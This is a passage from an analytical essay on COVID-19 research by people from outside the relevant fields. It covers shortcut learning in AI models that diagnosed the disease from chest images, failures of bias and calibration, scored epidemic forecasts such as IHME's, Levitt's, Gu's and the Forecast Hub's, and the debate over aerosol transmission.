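Even when both groups were adults, the X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19 often came from different places. Hospitals use different machines and settings, and put different markings on their films. If every COVID-19 image comes from one collection and every other image from another, a program that has learned to identify the collection will appear to recognise the disease. Roberts and colleagues cite an experiment by Maguolo and Nanni, who removed the lungs from the images. A program could still identify which collection an X-ray came from, with an AUC between 0.92 and almost 1.

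This problem had appeared by April 2020. That month's version of the review by Wynants and colleagues includes a CT program with a C index of 0.996, which its developers had validated on patients with COVID-19 from China and people without it from the United States. The review also includes a program with exactly the same scores as COVNet, which is almost certainly COVNet, and rates it at high risk of bias.

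A model could also predict the diagnosis from signs of how ill a patient is. Patients usually stand for a chest X-ray, with the beam passing from back to front, but staff X-ray them from the front if they are too ill to stand. A model may therefore associate the front view with severe disease without detecting anything in the lungs.

Other researchers unknowingly tested models on images they had already used for training. Compilers of public datasets copied images from one another's collections, and Roberts and colleagues call the results "Frankenstein datasets". If collection B includes an X-ray copied from collection A, a researcher who trains a model on A and tests it on B believes the two are independent, but the training data already included that X-ray and its correct label. The compiler of one widely used dataset combined several others without realising that one of them already contained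 another.

CT scans carry a similar risk, because each scan consists of many slices. Eleven of the 18 deep-learning papers on CT diagnosis analysed single slices or parts of slices. If some slices from a patient are in the training set and others are in the test set, the program may recognise the patient. Researchers can prevent this by keeping all of a patient's images in the same set.

Some labels were also unreliable, because anyone could upload an image to many of the public collections and label it as COVID-19. Labels based on PCR were better, but researchers could not use them to show that a program outperformed PCR, although the rapid review's comparison with COVNet seems to imply that they could. If the swab misses an infection, the patient is labelled healthy, and a program that correctly detects the disease is counted as wrong.

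When hundreds of researchers compete for the best score on the same public images, the winning methods tend to be those that happen to suit those images. Roberts and colleagues warn that this can happen even if every study takes proper precautions.

### Testing the models at other hospitals

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, measured how much of a model's apparent accuracy came from such accidents. They call them "shortcuts", features that happen to go with the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease. They built their own models in the same way as several published ones, using two datasets:

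| Dataset | X-rays with COVID-19 | X-rays without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical of published work | 408, mostly copied from scientific papers and websites | 112,120, from one American hospital |
| Designed as a fairer test | 1,596, from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270, from one hospital in Valencia |

Models trained on the typical dataset did very well on new images from the same dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. If performance means the advantage over guessing, a model's AUC would fall from 0.99 to about 0.75.

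DeGrave and colleagues expected the Spanish dataset to be safer, since all its images came from one region and one research team had published them. But models trained on it also did well on images from the same dataset and poorly on images from the others. Its positive and negative images still came from different collections made at different times.

The researchers tested two other possible causes of the drop, and it persisted in both tests. The neural network might have been too complex, so they tried simpler models, but performance fell just as much. The two datasets might also have defined COVID-19 differently. Images copied from scientific papers probably show lung damage, while a Spanish patient with a positive swab might have clear lungs. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison, counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

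DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the shortcuts the models were using. Maps of the regions that most influenced the models sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image and, frequently, the letters that radiographers place on a film to mark the patient's left or right side. To check whether these letters mattered, the researchers swapped them between X-rays. A letter in the style common among COVID-19 images raised the models' predicted odds of the disease, and a letter in the other style lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the collarbones, whose place in the image depends on how the patient is positioned, to the top edge also raised the predicted odds.

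External validation does not reveal every shortcut. If more men than women in both datasets have COVID-19, a model that can detect a patient's sex from an X-ray will do better than chance on both. The researchers found that models could reliably detect sex and the direction of the X-ray beam across datasets. They concluded that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their models' performance.

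DeGrave and colleagues tested rebuilt models, so the drop may have been different for any particular published program. But they followed the published methods closely, and their result shows why a near-perfect score on images from the original collection was not good evidence that a program could diagnose COVID-19.

### What a radiologist or statistician might have caught

A radiologist who looked at the images would surely have noticed that the pneumonia patients were toddlers. They would also have known that very ill patients are X-rayed from the front, and that doctors tend to publish unusual or severe cases. Many teams shrank their X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for networks designed for everyday photographs. A radiologist might have asked whether faint signs of disease would still be visible.

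They might also have questioned the whole project. According to *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* (2022), two European radiology societies strongly advised against using chest X-rays as a first-line test for COVID-19. Some doctors still hoped to use X-rays to sort patients arriving at a busy hospital, so the advice did not make the research pointless. But such a program needs to be trained on X-rays from the kinds of patients who arrive there, including those with mild disease.

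A clinical statistician would have asked different questions, such as whether there were enough patients, whether those without COVID-19 came from the same population as those with it, and whether about 20% of the people given a 20% risk turned out to have the disease. This last property is called calibration. Researchers had checked it with a standard plot for only one of the 75 imaging models in the 2021 update by Wynants and colleagues.

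Neither specialist would necessarily have found duplicate images hidden in a merged dataset. Finding them requires tracing where each file came from, which machine-learning researchers ought to know how to do. Some shortcuts are also hard to see. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested four collections of COVID-19 X-rays by training programs to separate positive from negative images using only one incidental property, such as sharpness. If a program can do this better than chance, the collection contains a shortcut. COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, had shortcuts in both sharpness and contrast, while the three collections assembled by medical professionals had neither.

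This comes unusually close to comparing outsiders' work with specialists' work, and the specialists did better. But it compares only four collections, and it concerns the people who assembled the data, who often did not build the models. One of the three clean collections came from the Valencia project that also supplied the Spanish COVID-19 images for DeGrave's experiment. Models in that experiment still learned shortcuts because the images without COVID-19 came from elsewhere, so good medical curation does not help much if someone later combines the images carelessly.

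It is not known whether teams with a radiologist or statistician made fewer of these mistakes. The University of Cambridge describes a lack of involvement from radiologists and clinicians as a widespread flaw in the studies, but does not say how many studies had it. Roberts and colleagues list seven kinds of information they extracted from each paper, including sample size and type of validation but not the authors' fields. Wynants and colleagues do not report authors' backgrounds, and neither do the general audits of COVID-19 papers.

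The models' flaws offer an indirect clue that many people who built imaging models may have known too little about the patients. Roberts and colleagues found a high risk of bias in the choice of patients in 45 of 61 imaging papers (74%), compared with 18% of the prognostic models in the final update by Wynants and colleagues. Researchers usually need hospital records to predict which patients will die, so those who built prognostic models probably had a colleague at the hospital who knew who the patients were. About half of the imaging papers used public data that anyone could download.

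This is far from proof, because different reviewers made the two sets of judgements and public images would have caused problems for doctors too. DeGrave and colleagues attribute the early systems to both AI researchers and radiologists, so radiologists also co-wrote some of the imaging papers.

The reviewers found a high risk of bias in the statistical analysis of 87% of the prognostic models, even though the teams had access to hospital data. The typical new model used data on 414 people, of whom 74 had the outcome it was meant to predict. With so few cases, a model can easily fit chance patterns in the sample. Many of these teams probably needed a statistician more than another doctor. A quarter of the models had serious problems only in the analysis, which Wynants and colleagues think better statistics could have avoided.

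People with backgrounds in mathematics and computing also did much of the work of exposing the failures. Michael Roberts worked in an applied mathematics department. Four of his team's ten reviewers had clinical backgrounds, and the team paired each of them with a non-clinician. DeGrave and his colleagues worked in a school of computer science, though they also had a link to a training programme for physician-scientists. They used machine-learning methods to find shortcuts, so some outsiders had the skills to detect these errors, but many published without using them.

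### Bias in prediction models outside COVID-19

Most machine-learning models for medical prediction were at high risk of bias even before the pandemic, so the 97% failure rate is not strong evidence against the people who entered the field in 2020. *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2021) found this in a review of models from every medical specialty, using papers published in 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic hurried researchers or drew in newcomers. Nine of the eleven reviewers also worked on the COVID-19 review by Wynants and colleagues, so the two groups probably applied similar standards.

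Smaller and more recent reviews agree. *Diagnostic Prediction Models for Primary Care* (2025) examined AI models meant to help general practitioners diagnose patients, and *Risk prediction models for postoperative atrial fibrillation in patients with lung cancer* (2026) looked at models that predict an irregular heartbeat after surgery. For COVID-19 itself, Buttia (2023) offers another estimate of the quality of models that predict how patients will fare. All of these used PROBAST or reported their results in the same terms:

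| Review | Subject | High risk of bias | Low risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts and colleagues | COVID-19, from chest images | 54 of 61 (89%) | None |
| Wynants and colleagues, 2021 update | COVID-19, all kinds of model | 226 of 232 (97%) | None |
| Wynants and colleagues, final update | COVID-19, prognosis | 545 of 606 (90%) | 29 (5%) |
| Buttia | COVID-19, prognosis | 312 of 314 (99%) | 2 at most |
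| *Diagnostic Prediction Models for Primary Care* | Diagnosis in general practice | 9 of 15 (60%) | None |
| *Risk prediction models for postoperative atrial fibrillation* | Irregular heartbeat after lung surgery | 6 of 6 (100%) | None |

The 60% for general practice is weak evidence that its studies were better than those on COVID-19, because the sample is tiny and the other six studies were unclear. Buttia and Wynants's team graded overlapping literature, and their results differed by nine percentage points, although Buttia counted studies and Wynants's team counted models. A gap of a few points between COVID-19 and other subjects would therefore mean very little.

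At least one result is more favourable. *Application of machine learning for lung cancer survival prognostication* (2024) rated nine of 12 studies at low risk of bias. But it used a different checklist, which mainly covers whether researchers gave machine learning and older statistical methods the same data and treatment. A study could be rated at low risk even if it had too few patients or an unrepresentative sample.

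The high rate of bias is therefore poor evidence that outsiders lowered the standard of COVID-19 prediction models. PROBAST also gives so many models a failing rating that it barely distinguishes bad models from worse ones. A model that mishandled some missing blood test results gets the same overall rating as one that learned to recognise toddlers rather than COVID-19.

The specific errors are more informative than the overall PROBAST ratings, but some of them also predate 2020. DeGrave and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned to detect pneumonia from text printed on X-rays, and they note that researchers had combined data sources in the same risky way for other diseases. The rate of such mistakes in imaging papers before the pandemic would be a better baseline than the ratings. Until that rate is known, it is fair to blame lack of medical knowledge for the use of children's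 X-rays, but much less fair to blame it for small samples and missing calibration, which were common in models built by people who regularly worked in medicine.

### Whether hospitals used the models

Doctors may have used models that reviewers judged unfit for clinical use. About four in ten of the 381 new prognostic models in the final update by Wynants and colleagues came in a form that a doctor could use immediately, such as a web calculator or a points score. The reviewers advised against routine use of most of them until independent researchers had tested them. They also knew of prediction models that doctors had used without any scientific publication, which a review of papers could not assess.

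The better models also needed continued checking. Other researchers tested them in later periods and different places, and found that they had to be used with care. New variants, vaccination and changes in treatment can make a model's risk estimates too high or too low, even if it still ranks patients in roughly the right order.

Imaging programs for COVID-19 still receive favourable write-ups. *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies* (2025) reports AUCs of up to 0.95, with sensitivity and specificity above 90%, and describes the programs as reliable support for doctors' decisions. These figures come from experiments and do not show that hospitals adopted the programs or that patients benefited. To show a benefit, researchers would have to run a program on patients as they arrive and compare doctors' decisions with and without it.

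## Epidemic forecasts by people from outside epidemiology

Anyone can check a forecast of COVID-19 deaths against the later count. Outsiders and specialists often forecast deaths for the same places and weeks, so their results are easier to compare than those of clinical papers or diagnostic models, where reviewers had to judge the methods. In the largest comparison of forecasts, a particle physicist built one of the two most accurate individual models. The best-known failed forecast of 2020 came from health researchers whose own field was close to epidemic forecasting.

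### Transmission models and fitted curves

Epidemiologists usually forecast an epidemic by modelling how infection spreads. A common model, SEIR, divides the population into people who are susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious, and recovered or dead. In the simplest version, the number of new infections each day is β × S × I / N, where S and I are the numbers of susceptible and infectious people, N is the population, and β is how many people an infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. S falls as more people catch the disease, and β falls when people stay at home. But β can rise again when people start meeting again, and the modeller has to guess when that will happen.

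Instead of modelling transmission, a forecaster can fit a curve to past deaths. The forecaster picks a shape, such as a bell, adjusts its height, width and timing to match the deaths so far, and reads future deaths off the rest of the curve. This takes no knowledge of how the virus spreads, so people from other fields can do it easily. It may work well for a week or two. But the curve doesn't account for the number of people still susceptible or the end of a lockdown, so the forecast's accuracy depends on how closely future deaths follow the chosen shape.

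### The first IHME model

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington is best known for estimating how many people die of each disease around the world. In late March 2020 it published four-month forecasts of deaths and of the need for hospital beds and ventilators in every US state. White House officials cited them at press conferences. In Hawaii, policymakers with few epidemiologists to advise them used the forecasts when deciding whether to turn hotel rooms or a convention centre into hospital wards, according to *Mitigation Planning and Policies Informed by COVID-19 Modeling*. Hawaii had so few deaths then that IHME estimated its need for beds from the ratio of hospital admissions to deaths in seven harder-hit places.

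*The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* sets out IHME's reasons for choosing curve fitting. IHME's researchers objected that SEIR models predicted millions of American deaths because they assumed people mixed at random and left out how people would change their behaviour. The researchers also preferred to use deaths rather than cases, because places with few tests saved them for the very ill.

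The trouble came from the shape they picked. In the first version, daily deaths followed a bell curve:

deaths on day t = H × exp(−(t − T)² / 2σ²)

T is the day of the peak, H is the number of deaths on that day, and σ sets the width. Because the formula squares the number of days from the peak, forecast deaths fall at the same rate as they rose. If deaths climbed from almost nothing to their peak in four weeks, in the forecast they fell back to almost nothing in the next four. Half of all forecast deaths occurred by the peak, so the forecast total was about double the number of people who had died by then.

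Epidemics often rise much faster than they fall. Suppose each infected person infects three others before a lockdown and 0.9 afterwards, with five days between one infection and the next. Deaths then double about every three days on the way up but take about 33 days to halve on the way down. A symmetric curve cannot fit both the rise and the fall of such an epidemic, and in early April forecasters had data only for the steep rise.

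IHME forecast around 60,000 American deaths in the first wave. *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking* reports that the death toll passed this figure before the end of April and 125,000 by 1 July.

The biostatistician Nicholas Jewell and two colleagues, Joseph Lewnard and Britta Jewell, had criticised the IHME model in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April. They objected that it had no basis in how epidemics work, and that it assumed social distancing would have the same effect everywhere. They also worried that people would trust its precise-looking numbers more than they should. The first objection is not decisive, because a forecast can be accurate without explaining anything, and some models with little epidemiology in them later did well. The second is more damaging, because IHME used data from places past their peak to forecast the decline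 in places that had not yet reached it.

### How often deaths fell outside IHME's range

Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *Learning as We Go*, tested the forecasts without taking a position on the method. IHME gave a 95% prediction interval with each forecast, meaning a range that should contain the true number 95 times in 100. Marchant and colleagues checked how often the next day's reported deaths in each state fell inside it:

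| Forecast for | Inside the range | Deaths below the range | Deaths above the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | 27% | 47% | 26% |
| 31 March | 33% | 16% | 51% |
| 1 April | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| 2 April | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| 4 April | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| 17 April | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 29 April | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| 2 May | 45% | 47% | 8% |

On the first four days, reported deaths fell outside the forecast range in between 51% and 76% of states, when the expected share was about 5%. Some of these misses may reflect how states reported deaths. 30 March was a Monday, when counts tend to be low after the weekend, and the errors switched direction on the Tuesday. A smooth curve cannot follow such swings, but the range for reported deaths should have been wide enough to include them.

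IHME's ranges did better in April because they were much wider. A range of zero to several hundred deaths nearly always includes the actual number, but it is of little use to a hospital. Marchant and colleagues found that the central forecasts were no more accurate than before, and possibly less. When IHME narrowed the ranges again in early May, the death counts in more than half of the states fell outside them.

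That May version was a new kind of model, which kept a curve for deaths but fitted an SEIR model to it. *The Use of System Dynamics Methodology* describes how this let IHME account for distancing rules, people's movements and testing, and predict a resurgence if states lifted their restrictions. In late May IHME also replaced the fixed curve with splines, flexible curves made of short joined pieces, which do not have to fall as fast as they rose.

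The changes did not immediately put IHME's forecasts among the best. *Interpretable Sequence Learning for COVID-19 Forecasting* (2020) compares its own model with IHME's on six dates from May to September 2020. IHME's average error was larger on every date, and almost three times as large in late August. This comparison deserves only modest weight because a rival team chose it. By the following winter, IHME was forecasting more than 500,000 American deaths by March 2021, in line with other prominent models. The count passed 500,000 in late February.

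IHME's researchers had spent their careers measuring death and disease, though people sometimes use this episode as an example of outsiders blundering into epidemiology. One of them, Simon Hay, was well known for mapping malaria. Several would probably count as outbreak scientists under Sikdar and colleagues' rule, which requires one earlier paper. They knew the transmission models and chose not to use them. Marchant and his colleagues, who measured the failure of IHME's forecasts, worked in departments of statistics, mathematics and data science, so they were at least as far outside epidemiology as IHME's researchers.

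### Michael Levitt's forecasts

Michael Levitt is a Stanford biophysicist who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computer models of chemical systems. He told The Stanford Daily (2020) that he had started following the outbreak in China in January by dividing each day's total deaths by the previous day's. This ratio stays the same if an epidemic is growing exponentially, but Levitt saw the daily increase fall from 30% to 26%, 22% and 18%, and concluded that the outbreak was slowing down.

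Levitt forecast that China would have about 80,000 cases and 3,250 deaths. On 16 March the official counts were 80,298 and 3,245, News 96.5 reported. (Wuhan added 1,290 deaths to its count a month later.) His apparent accuracy made him famous as a forecaster, and he told reporters that the United States would be fine.

His next forecasts were much worse. In March 2020 he told Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, that he would be surprised if the country had ten deaths, according to Times Higher Education's *‘No regrets’ over Covid scepticism, says Nobelist Michael Levitt*. Israel had more than 3,000 by the end of the year. On 25 July Levitt tweeted that COVID-19 in the United States would be "done in 4 weeks with a total reported death below 170,000". He would consider it over once deaths from all causes had been at their normal level for a week.

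Reported deaths passed 170,000 in the middle of August. When the four weeks were up, Levitt acknowledged in an interview with the British website UnHerd that about 5,000 more Americans than normal were still dying each week. He said his mistake in the forecast had been to give a number instead of a range. He also said he had been "certainly wrong" about Israel, though he argued that he should have been counting excess deaths there too. He did not expect a substantial winter wave. The United States had a very large one, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) eventually counted 379,705 COVID-19 deaths for 2020.

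A range around Levitt's forecast would have helped only if it had been enormous. He was extrapolating a slowdown, and he and his colleagues came to favour S-shaped curves that level off at a final total. Like IHME's bell curve, these curves have the end of the epidemic built in. That suited China, where the authorities kept strict controls in place until there was hardly any virus left, but not a country where people were returning to bars and offices while the virus was still circulating.

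Times Higher Education reported in July 2020 that Levitt also believed an epidemic would stop once 15% of people had been infected. In the simplest transmission model, the share of people who must be immune is 1 − 1/R, where R is the number of people each infected person infects at the start. If R is 3, the share is 67%. A threshold of 15% implies an R of about 1.2, which is hard to reconcile with deaths that doubled every few days in March. Levitt thought many people might already have been partly immune, and differences in how many people each person meets can also lower the threshold. But a specialist would have wanted strong evidence before relying on a figure this low.

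Levitt complained that when he shared his results, nobody offered to check his numbers and people told him to stop talking that way. If so, they responded badly, because the numbers were easy to check and some were right. In 2023 he still regretted his forecast for the United States but insisted that his view of the pandemic would prove more accurate than that of Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College. Ferguson's team had warned of 2.2 million American deaths if nobody took action, but people did take action.

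### Youyang Gu's model

In April 2020, Youyang Gu, a 26-year-old data scientist, spent about a week building a model to forecast COVID-19 deaths. He had degrees in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology but no training in medicine or epidemiology, according to a profile published by NDTV (2021). He later said he had used only a laptop, a Twitter account and $20 for a web address.

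Gu's model had at its core an SEIR simulator, a standard tool in epidemiology. Around it he built a program that used standard machine learning to search many combinations of settings, such as how quickly the virus spread before and after a lockdown, for those that best reproduced the deaths recorded so far. The program then ran the simulator forward with those settings. Gu, an outsider, was therefore using the specialists' method in the same month that IHME, which was much closer to the field, was forecasting without it.

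On 3 May 2020 Gu appeared on CNN and forecast that the United States would reach 70,000 deaths on 5 May, 80,000 on 11 May, 90,000 on 18 May and 100,000 on 27 May. He later claimed to have got all four dates right, and Istmo's *La ciencia es un método para encontrar la verdad* (2021) agrees, allowing for some rounding. Anyone who correctly expected about 1,400 deaths a day would have got all four dates right, so the forecasts are not four separate successes. But a model that assumed daily deaths would fall after the peak as fast as they had risen would have missed the later dates.

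It is harder to say how much better Gu's forecasts were than everyone else's. Marginal Revolution's *Profile of Youyang Gu, data scientist* (2021) quotes Jeremy Howard, a data scientist who was also not an epidemiologist, calling Gu's the only model "that seemed sane". An independent test, *A Case Study in Model Failure* (2020), compares daily death forecasts for New York State from Gu, IHME, the University of Texas and Los Alamos National Laboratory up to early June, and finds that none of them stood out. Only 10.2% of the four models' forecasts came within 10% of the recorded deaths, a demanding standard because one state's daily count fluctuates a lot.

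Gu wrote on his website that the CDC was citing his model by the end of April. He stopped forecasting deaths in November 2020, saying that several other accurate models had appeared and his was no longer needed. He then estimated when the country would reach herd immunity, but in 2021 he said publicly that he no longer expected it that year. MIT Technology Review's *Lessons from the pandemic’s superstar data scientist, Youyang Gu* (2021) quotes him as wanting to "let the other modelers and experts do their work".

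Gu and Levitt fit the expectation that outsiders do better when they take specialists' knowledge seriously. But they are only two people, and their forecasts are famous because of how they turned out.

### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub allows a fairer comparison because its forecasters entered before anyone knew how well they would do. The CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set it up in April 2020, and any team could submit forecasts each week in a common format, whatever its methods. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, more than 90 teams did so, including universities, companies and private individuals. Two of the contributors gave a secondary school as their affiliation.

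Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models on forecasts of weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks from late April 2020 to late October 2021. A model needed eligible forecasts for at least 47 of those weeks to be included. Gu is a co-author, but he stopped forecasting too early for his model to qualify.

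Cramer and colleagues used the weighted interval score, in which lower is better. Each team gave several ranges for the same number, from narrow to wide. Each range's score is its width, plus a penalty if the true number falls outside it. For a 50% range, the penalty is four times the distance by which it missed. If a team's 50% range is 40 to 60 deaths and 30 people die, the range scores 20 for its width and 40 for missing by 10, a total of 60. A more cautious team's range of 25 to 75 would score 50. If 50 people had died instead, the first range would have scored 20 and the cautious one still 50. Forecasters therefore do best by giving ranges that match how unsure they are.

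The baseline was a model that simply expected next week's deaths to equal last week's, with a range taken from past changes. Eighteen of the 28 models beat it. One of the 18 was the hub's own combined forecast, so 17 of the 26 remaining models did better than assuming that nothing would change. Cramer and colleagues give each model's error relative to the baseline, after allowing for how hard its forecasts were. The table shows some of the results, with descriptions of the teams drawn from the contributors' affiliations and known work:

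| Model | Team | Error relative to baseline | Outcomes inside 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined forecast | Forecast Hub | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | Computer scientist and biostatistician | 0.63 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | Particle physicist | 0.64 | 86% |
| OliverWyman-Navigator | Management consultants | 0.72 | 82% |
| SteveMcConnell-CovidComplete | Software engineer | 0.74 | 80% |
| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | Established epidemic modellers | 0.77 | 71% |
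| IHME-SEIR | Health-metrics researchers | 0.79 | 59% |
| JHU_IDD-CovidSP | Mainly infectious disease epidemiologists | 0.99 | 82% |
| Baseline | Forecast Hub | 1.00 | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | Computer scientists | 1.37 | 31% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | Infectious disease modellers | 3.17 | 87% |

Several outsiders did very well, and some specialists did no better than the baseline. But other outsiders ranked near the bottom. The 95% ranges from UCLA's computer scientists contained the true number less than a third of the time. A team from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, a leading centre for epidemic modelling, had the worst score. Its ranges contained the true number about as often as the baseline's did, so a few forecasts that were far off probably account for most of its error.

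Cramer and colleagues did not sort the teams by background, and no published analysis appears to have done so. A table of selected teams cannot replace such an analysis. Affiliations are an unreliable measure of experience, since an engineering department may employ people who have modelled epidemics for years. The 28 models also exclude those of teams that gave up early. If outsiders with bad models gave up sooner than specialists with bad models, the outsiders who lasted 47 weeks would look better than outsiders in general. Some specialists had probably built their models mainly to compare policies rather than to forecast the next month's deaths. The forecasts and the contributors' names are public, so someone could test whether each person's publications before 2020 predicted accuracy.

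Cramer and colleagues compared the models' methods and data. Some of the good models simulated transmission, and others mostly extrapolated trends. Extra data, such as records of people's movements, did not guarantee accuracy.

The combined forecast beat every individual model overall. The hub made it by taking a plain average of all the teams' forecasts until late July 2020, and the median after that. It was the best forecast less often than any other model, but it was in the better half more than three-quarters of the time, and it beat the baseline in every state. It did poorly at turning points and, like most of the individual models, was too low while deaths were rising and too high while they were falling. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, its 95% ranges contained the actual number of deaths less than 80% of the time.

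A median also limits the effect of an outsider's mistake. One absurd forecast among forty barely changes it, and a model that errs in a different direction from the rest can make it more accurate. Each of the 28 models was the most accurate for some places and weeks. The hub could therefore accept forecasts from almost anyone without first judging who was qualified. However, Cramer and colleagues did not test how much the outsiders' models added to the median's accuracy, and a median gives no protection if most teams make the same mistake.

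### Experts, laypeople and practised forecasters

Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, compared people's own judgements rather than their models. In April 2020 they asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public four questions about the pandemic up to the end of the year. Each person gave a best guess and a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. The table shows how many ranges did:

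| Question | Experts | Most numerate quarter of the public | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 36% | 16% | 10% |
| Infections in the UK | 40% | 12% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections worldwide | 42% | 10% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections in the UK | 57% | 27% | 20% |

All the figures would have been about 75% if the forecasters had judged their own uncertainty correctly. The experts were overconfident, and laypeople, even those who were good with numbers, were far more overconfident. Both groups tended to underestimate deaths. The UK had 75,346 deaths by the end of 2020, but the median guess was 30,000 among experts and 20,000 among laypeople.

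The gap shows that relevant knowledge helped, but it is little evidence of how well outsiders forecast. Only 19 of the experts were epidemiologists. Another 65 were statisticians and 44 were mathematical modellers, and some in both groups may never have worked on an infectious disease. Recchia and colleagues did not report results by profession. Two of the questions also tested knowledge as much as foresight, because an expert could look up early estimates of the fatality rate. For everything except deaths, the "true" answers were estimates.

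Professional infectious disease modellers could be badly overconfident too. Recchia and colleagues describe a survey from mid-March 2020 in which 18 of them forecast how many cases the United States would have reported by 29 March. The actual count, 139,061, was higher than 15 of the 18 had thought plausible.

Practice at forecasting may make up for some missing knowledge. Recchia and colleagues cite evidence that users of Metaculus, a website where people make and score forecasts, beat infectious disease modellers on several questions about COVID-19. But experts came closer on the number of American deaths in 2020. In early May of that year, their median forecast was 256,000 and the Metaculus users' was 197,000, both far below the final 379,705. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises two studies that compared combined human forecasts with models in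 Germany, Poland and the UK. People were generally better than the models at predicting cases and worse at predicting deaths, even when the researchers included only self-described experts.

### What public scoring changed

Public scoring exposed the flaws in IHME's first model within weeks, whereas peer review did not do the same for the diagnostic imaging models. Marchant and colleagues needed only dated forecasts, published ranges and the next day's deaths to test IHME's model. They did not need its code or a view on whether curve fitting was legitimate. Public scoring also brought a young man with no credentials to the CDC's attention, and it showed that a physicist and a software engineer could forecast better than several groups of epidemiologists.

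A single successful forecast was much less informative than a good record in the hub, which scored each team on thousands of forecasts over several waves. Luck cannot explain a good record for that long. Anyone who trusted Levitt in March 2020 because of his forecast for China would have been misled about Israel a few weeks later.

Scoring forecasts does not ensure that anyone acts on the results. Ioannidis et al. (2020), who include two of Marchant's co-authors, argue that epidemic forecasting has kept thriving after large errors because those errors rarely had serious consequences for the forecasters. IHME revised its model after criticism but remained prominent throughout.

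The hub also started too late to inform the decisions that mattered most. Only four models qualified for evaluation when the scoring period began in late April 2020, after governments had already closed schools and businesses. The hub could not have scored the forecasts behind those decisions anyway, because governments needed to know what would happen over several months with and without restrictions, and only one of those outcomes could be observed. Forecasts in the hub were 76% less accurate at four weeks than at one, and the few teams that looked 20 weeks ahead had around three to four times their one-week error.

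## Aerosol scientists and airborne transmission

For more than a year, a group of engineers, chemists and physicists contradicted the World Health Organization (WHO) on how the virus spread from person to person, and they were largely right. Death counts could not settle this dispute, although they could settle arguments among forecasters within a few weeks. The group is the strongest case for outsiders in COVID-19 research, but several of its members had been studying airborne transmission since long before the pandemic.

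### Why particle size mattered

People give off wet particles of many sizes when they breathe, talk or cough. In early 2020 specialists in infection control, who advise hospitals on how to stop diseases spreading, sorted these particles into droplets and aerosols. Droplets are heavy and fall to the ground within seconds, while aerosols are light enough to float, so other people can breathe them in. WHO guidance put the dividing line at a diameter of 5 micrometres (µm), or five thousandths of a millimetre.

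Advice to the public depended on whether droplets or floating particles carried the virus. Linsey Marr, an environmental engineer at Virginia Tech, explains the difference in NPR's *This MacArthur 'genius' knew the initial theory of COVID transmission was flawed* (2023). Droplets rarely travel more than about six feet (2 m), so people can avoid them by keeping apart. Floating particles travel much further, so people need good masks, filters or ventilation to protect themselves.

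The type of mask matters too. A loose surgical mask stops droplets from landing on the nose and mouth, but air leaks in around its edges. A respirator such as an N95 seals against the face, so the wearer breathes through the filter. If the virus floats in the air, meeting outdoors is also much safer than meeting indoors, and plastic screens between desks do little good.

### The case against airborne spread

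On 28 March 2020, WHO said on social media that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne" and called claims to the contrary misinformation. It made an exception for a few medical procedures that specialists believed produced aerosols, such as passing a tube into a patient's windpipe. It recommended N95 respirators to health workers for those procedures only.

In *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022) report that WHO took the ease of infection at close range as proof that droplets and contaminated surfaces spread the virus. They also report that some WHO advisers implied the virus would be far more contagious if it were airborne. Their account needs some caution, because they were leading advocates for recognizing airborne transmission.

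WHO commissioned a review of airborne spread that considered only whether researchers had found live virus in the air. According to Jimenez and colleagues, nobody had found the live pathogen in the air for tuberculosis, measles or chickenpox, which specialists already accepted as airborne.

Jimenez and colleagues also suspect less scientific motives. Respirators were scarce, better ventilation would cost governments money, and officials who had denounced a claim as misinformation would be embarrassed to adopt it. These motives are plausible, but there is little evidence for them, and nobody knows how much they mattered.

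The specialists had their own evidence from hospitals. Chagla, Hota and colleagues (2020), in *Airborne Transmission of COVID-19*, wrote that spread beyond 2 m seemed "rare at best" among more than 10,000 hospital patients in Canada and elsewhere. Canadian hospitals routinely took precautions only against droplets and contact, yet their staff did not catch the virus more often than the general population. In California, 121 health workers without N95 respirators were exposed to a patient who had several aerosol-producing procedures, and three of them caught the virus. In Singapore, 41 workers were exposed in a similar way, and none caught it, though only six wore N95s.

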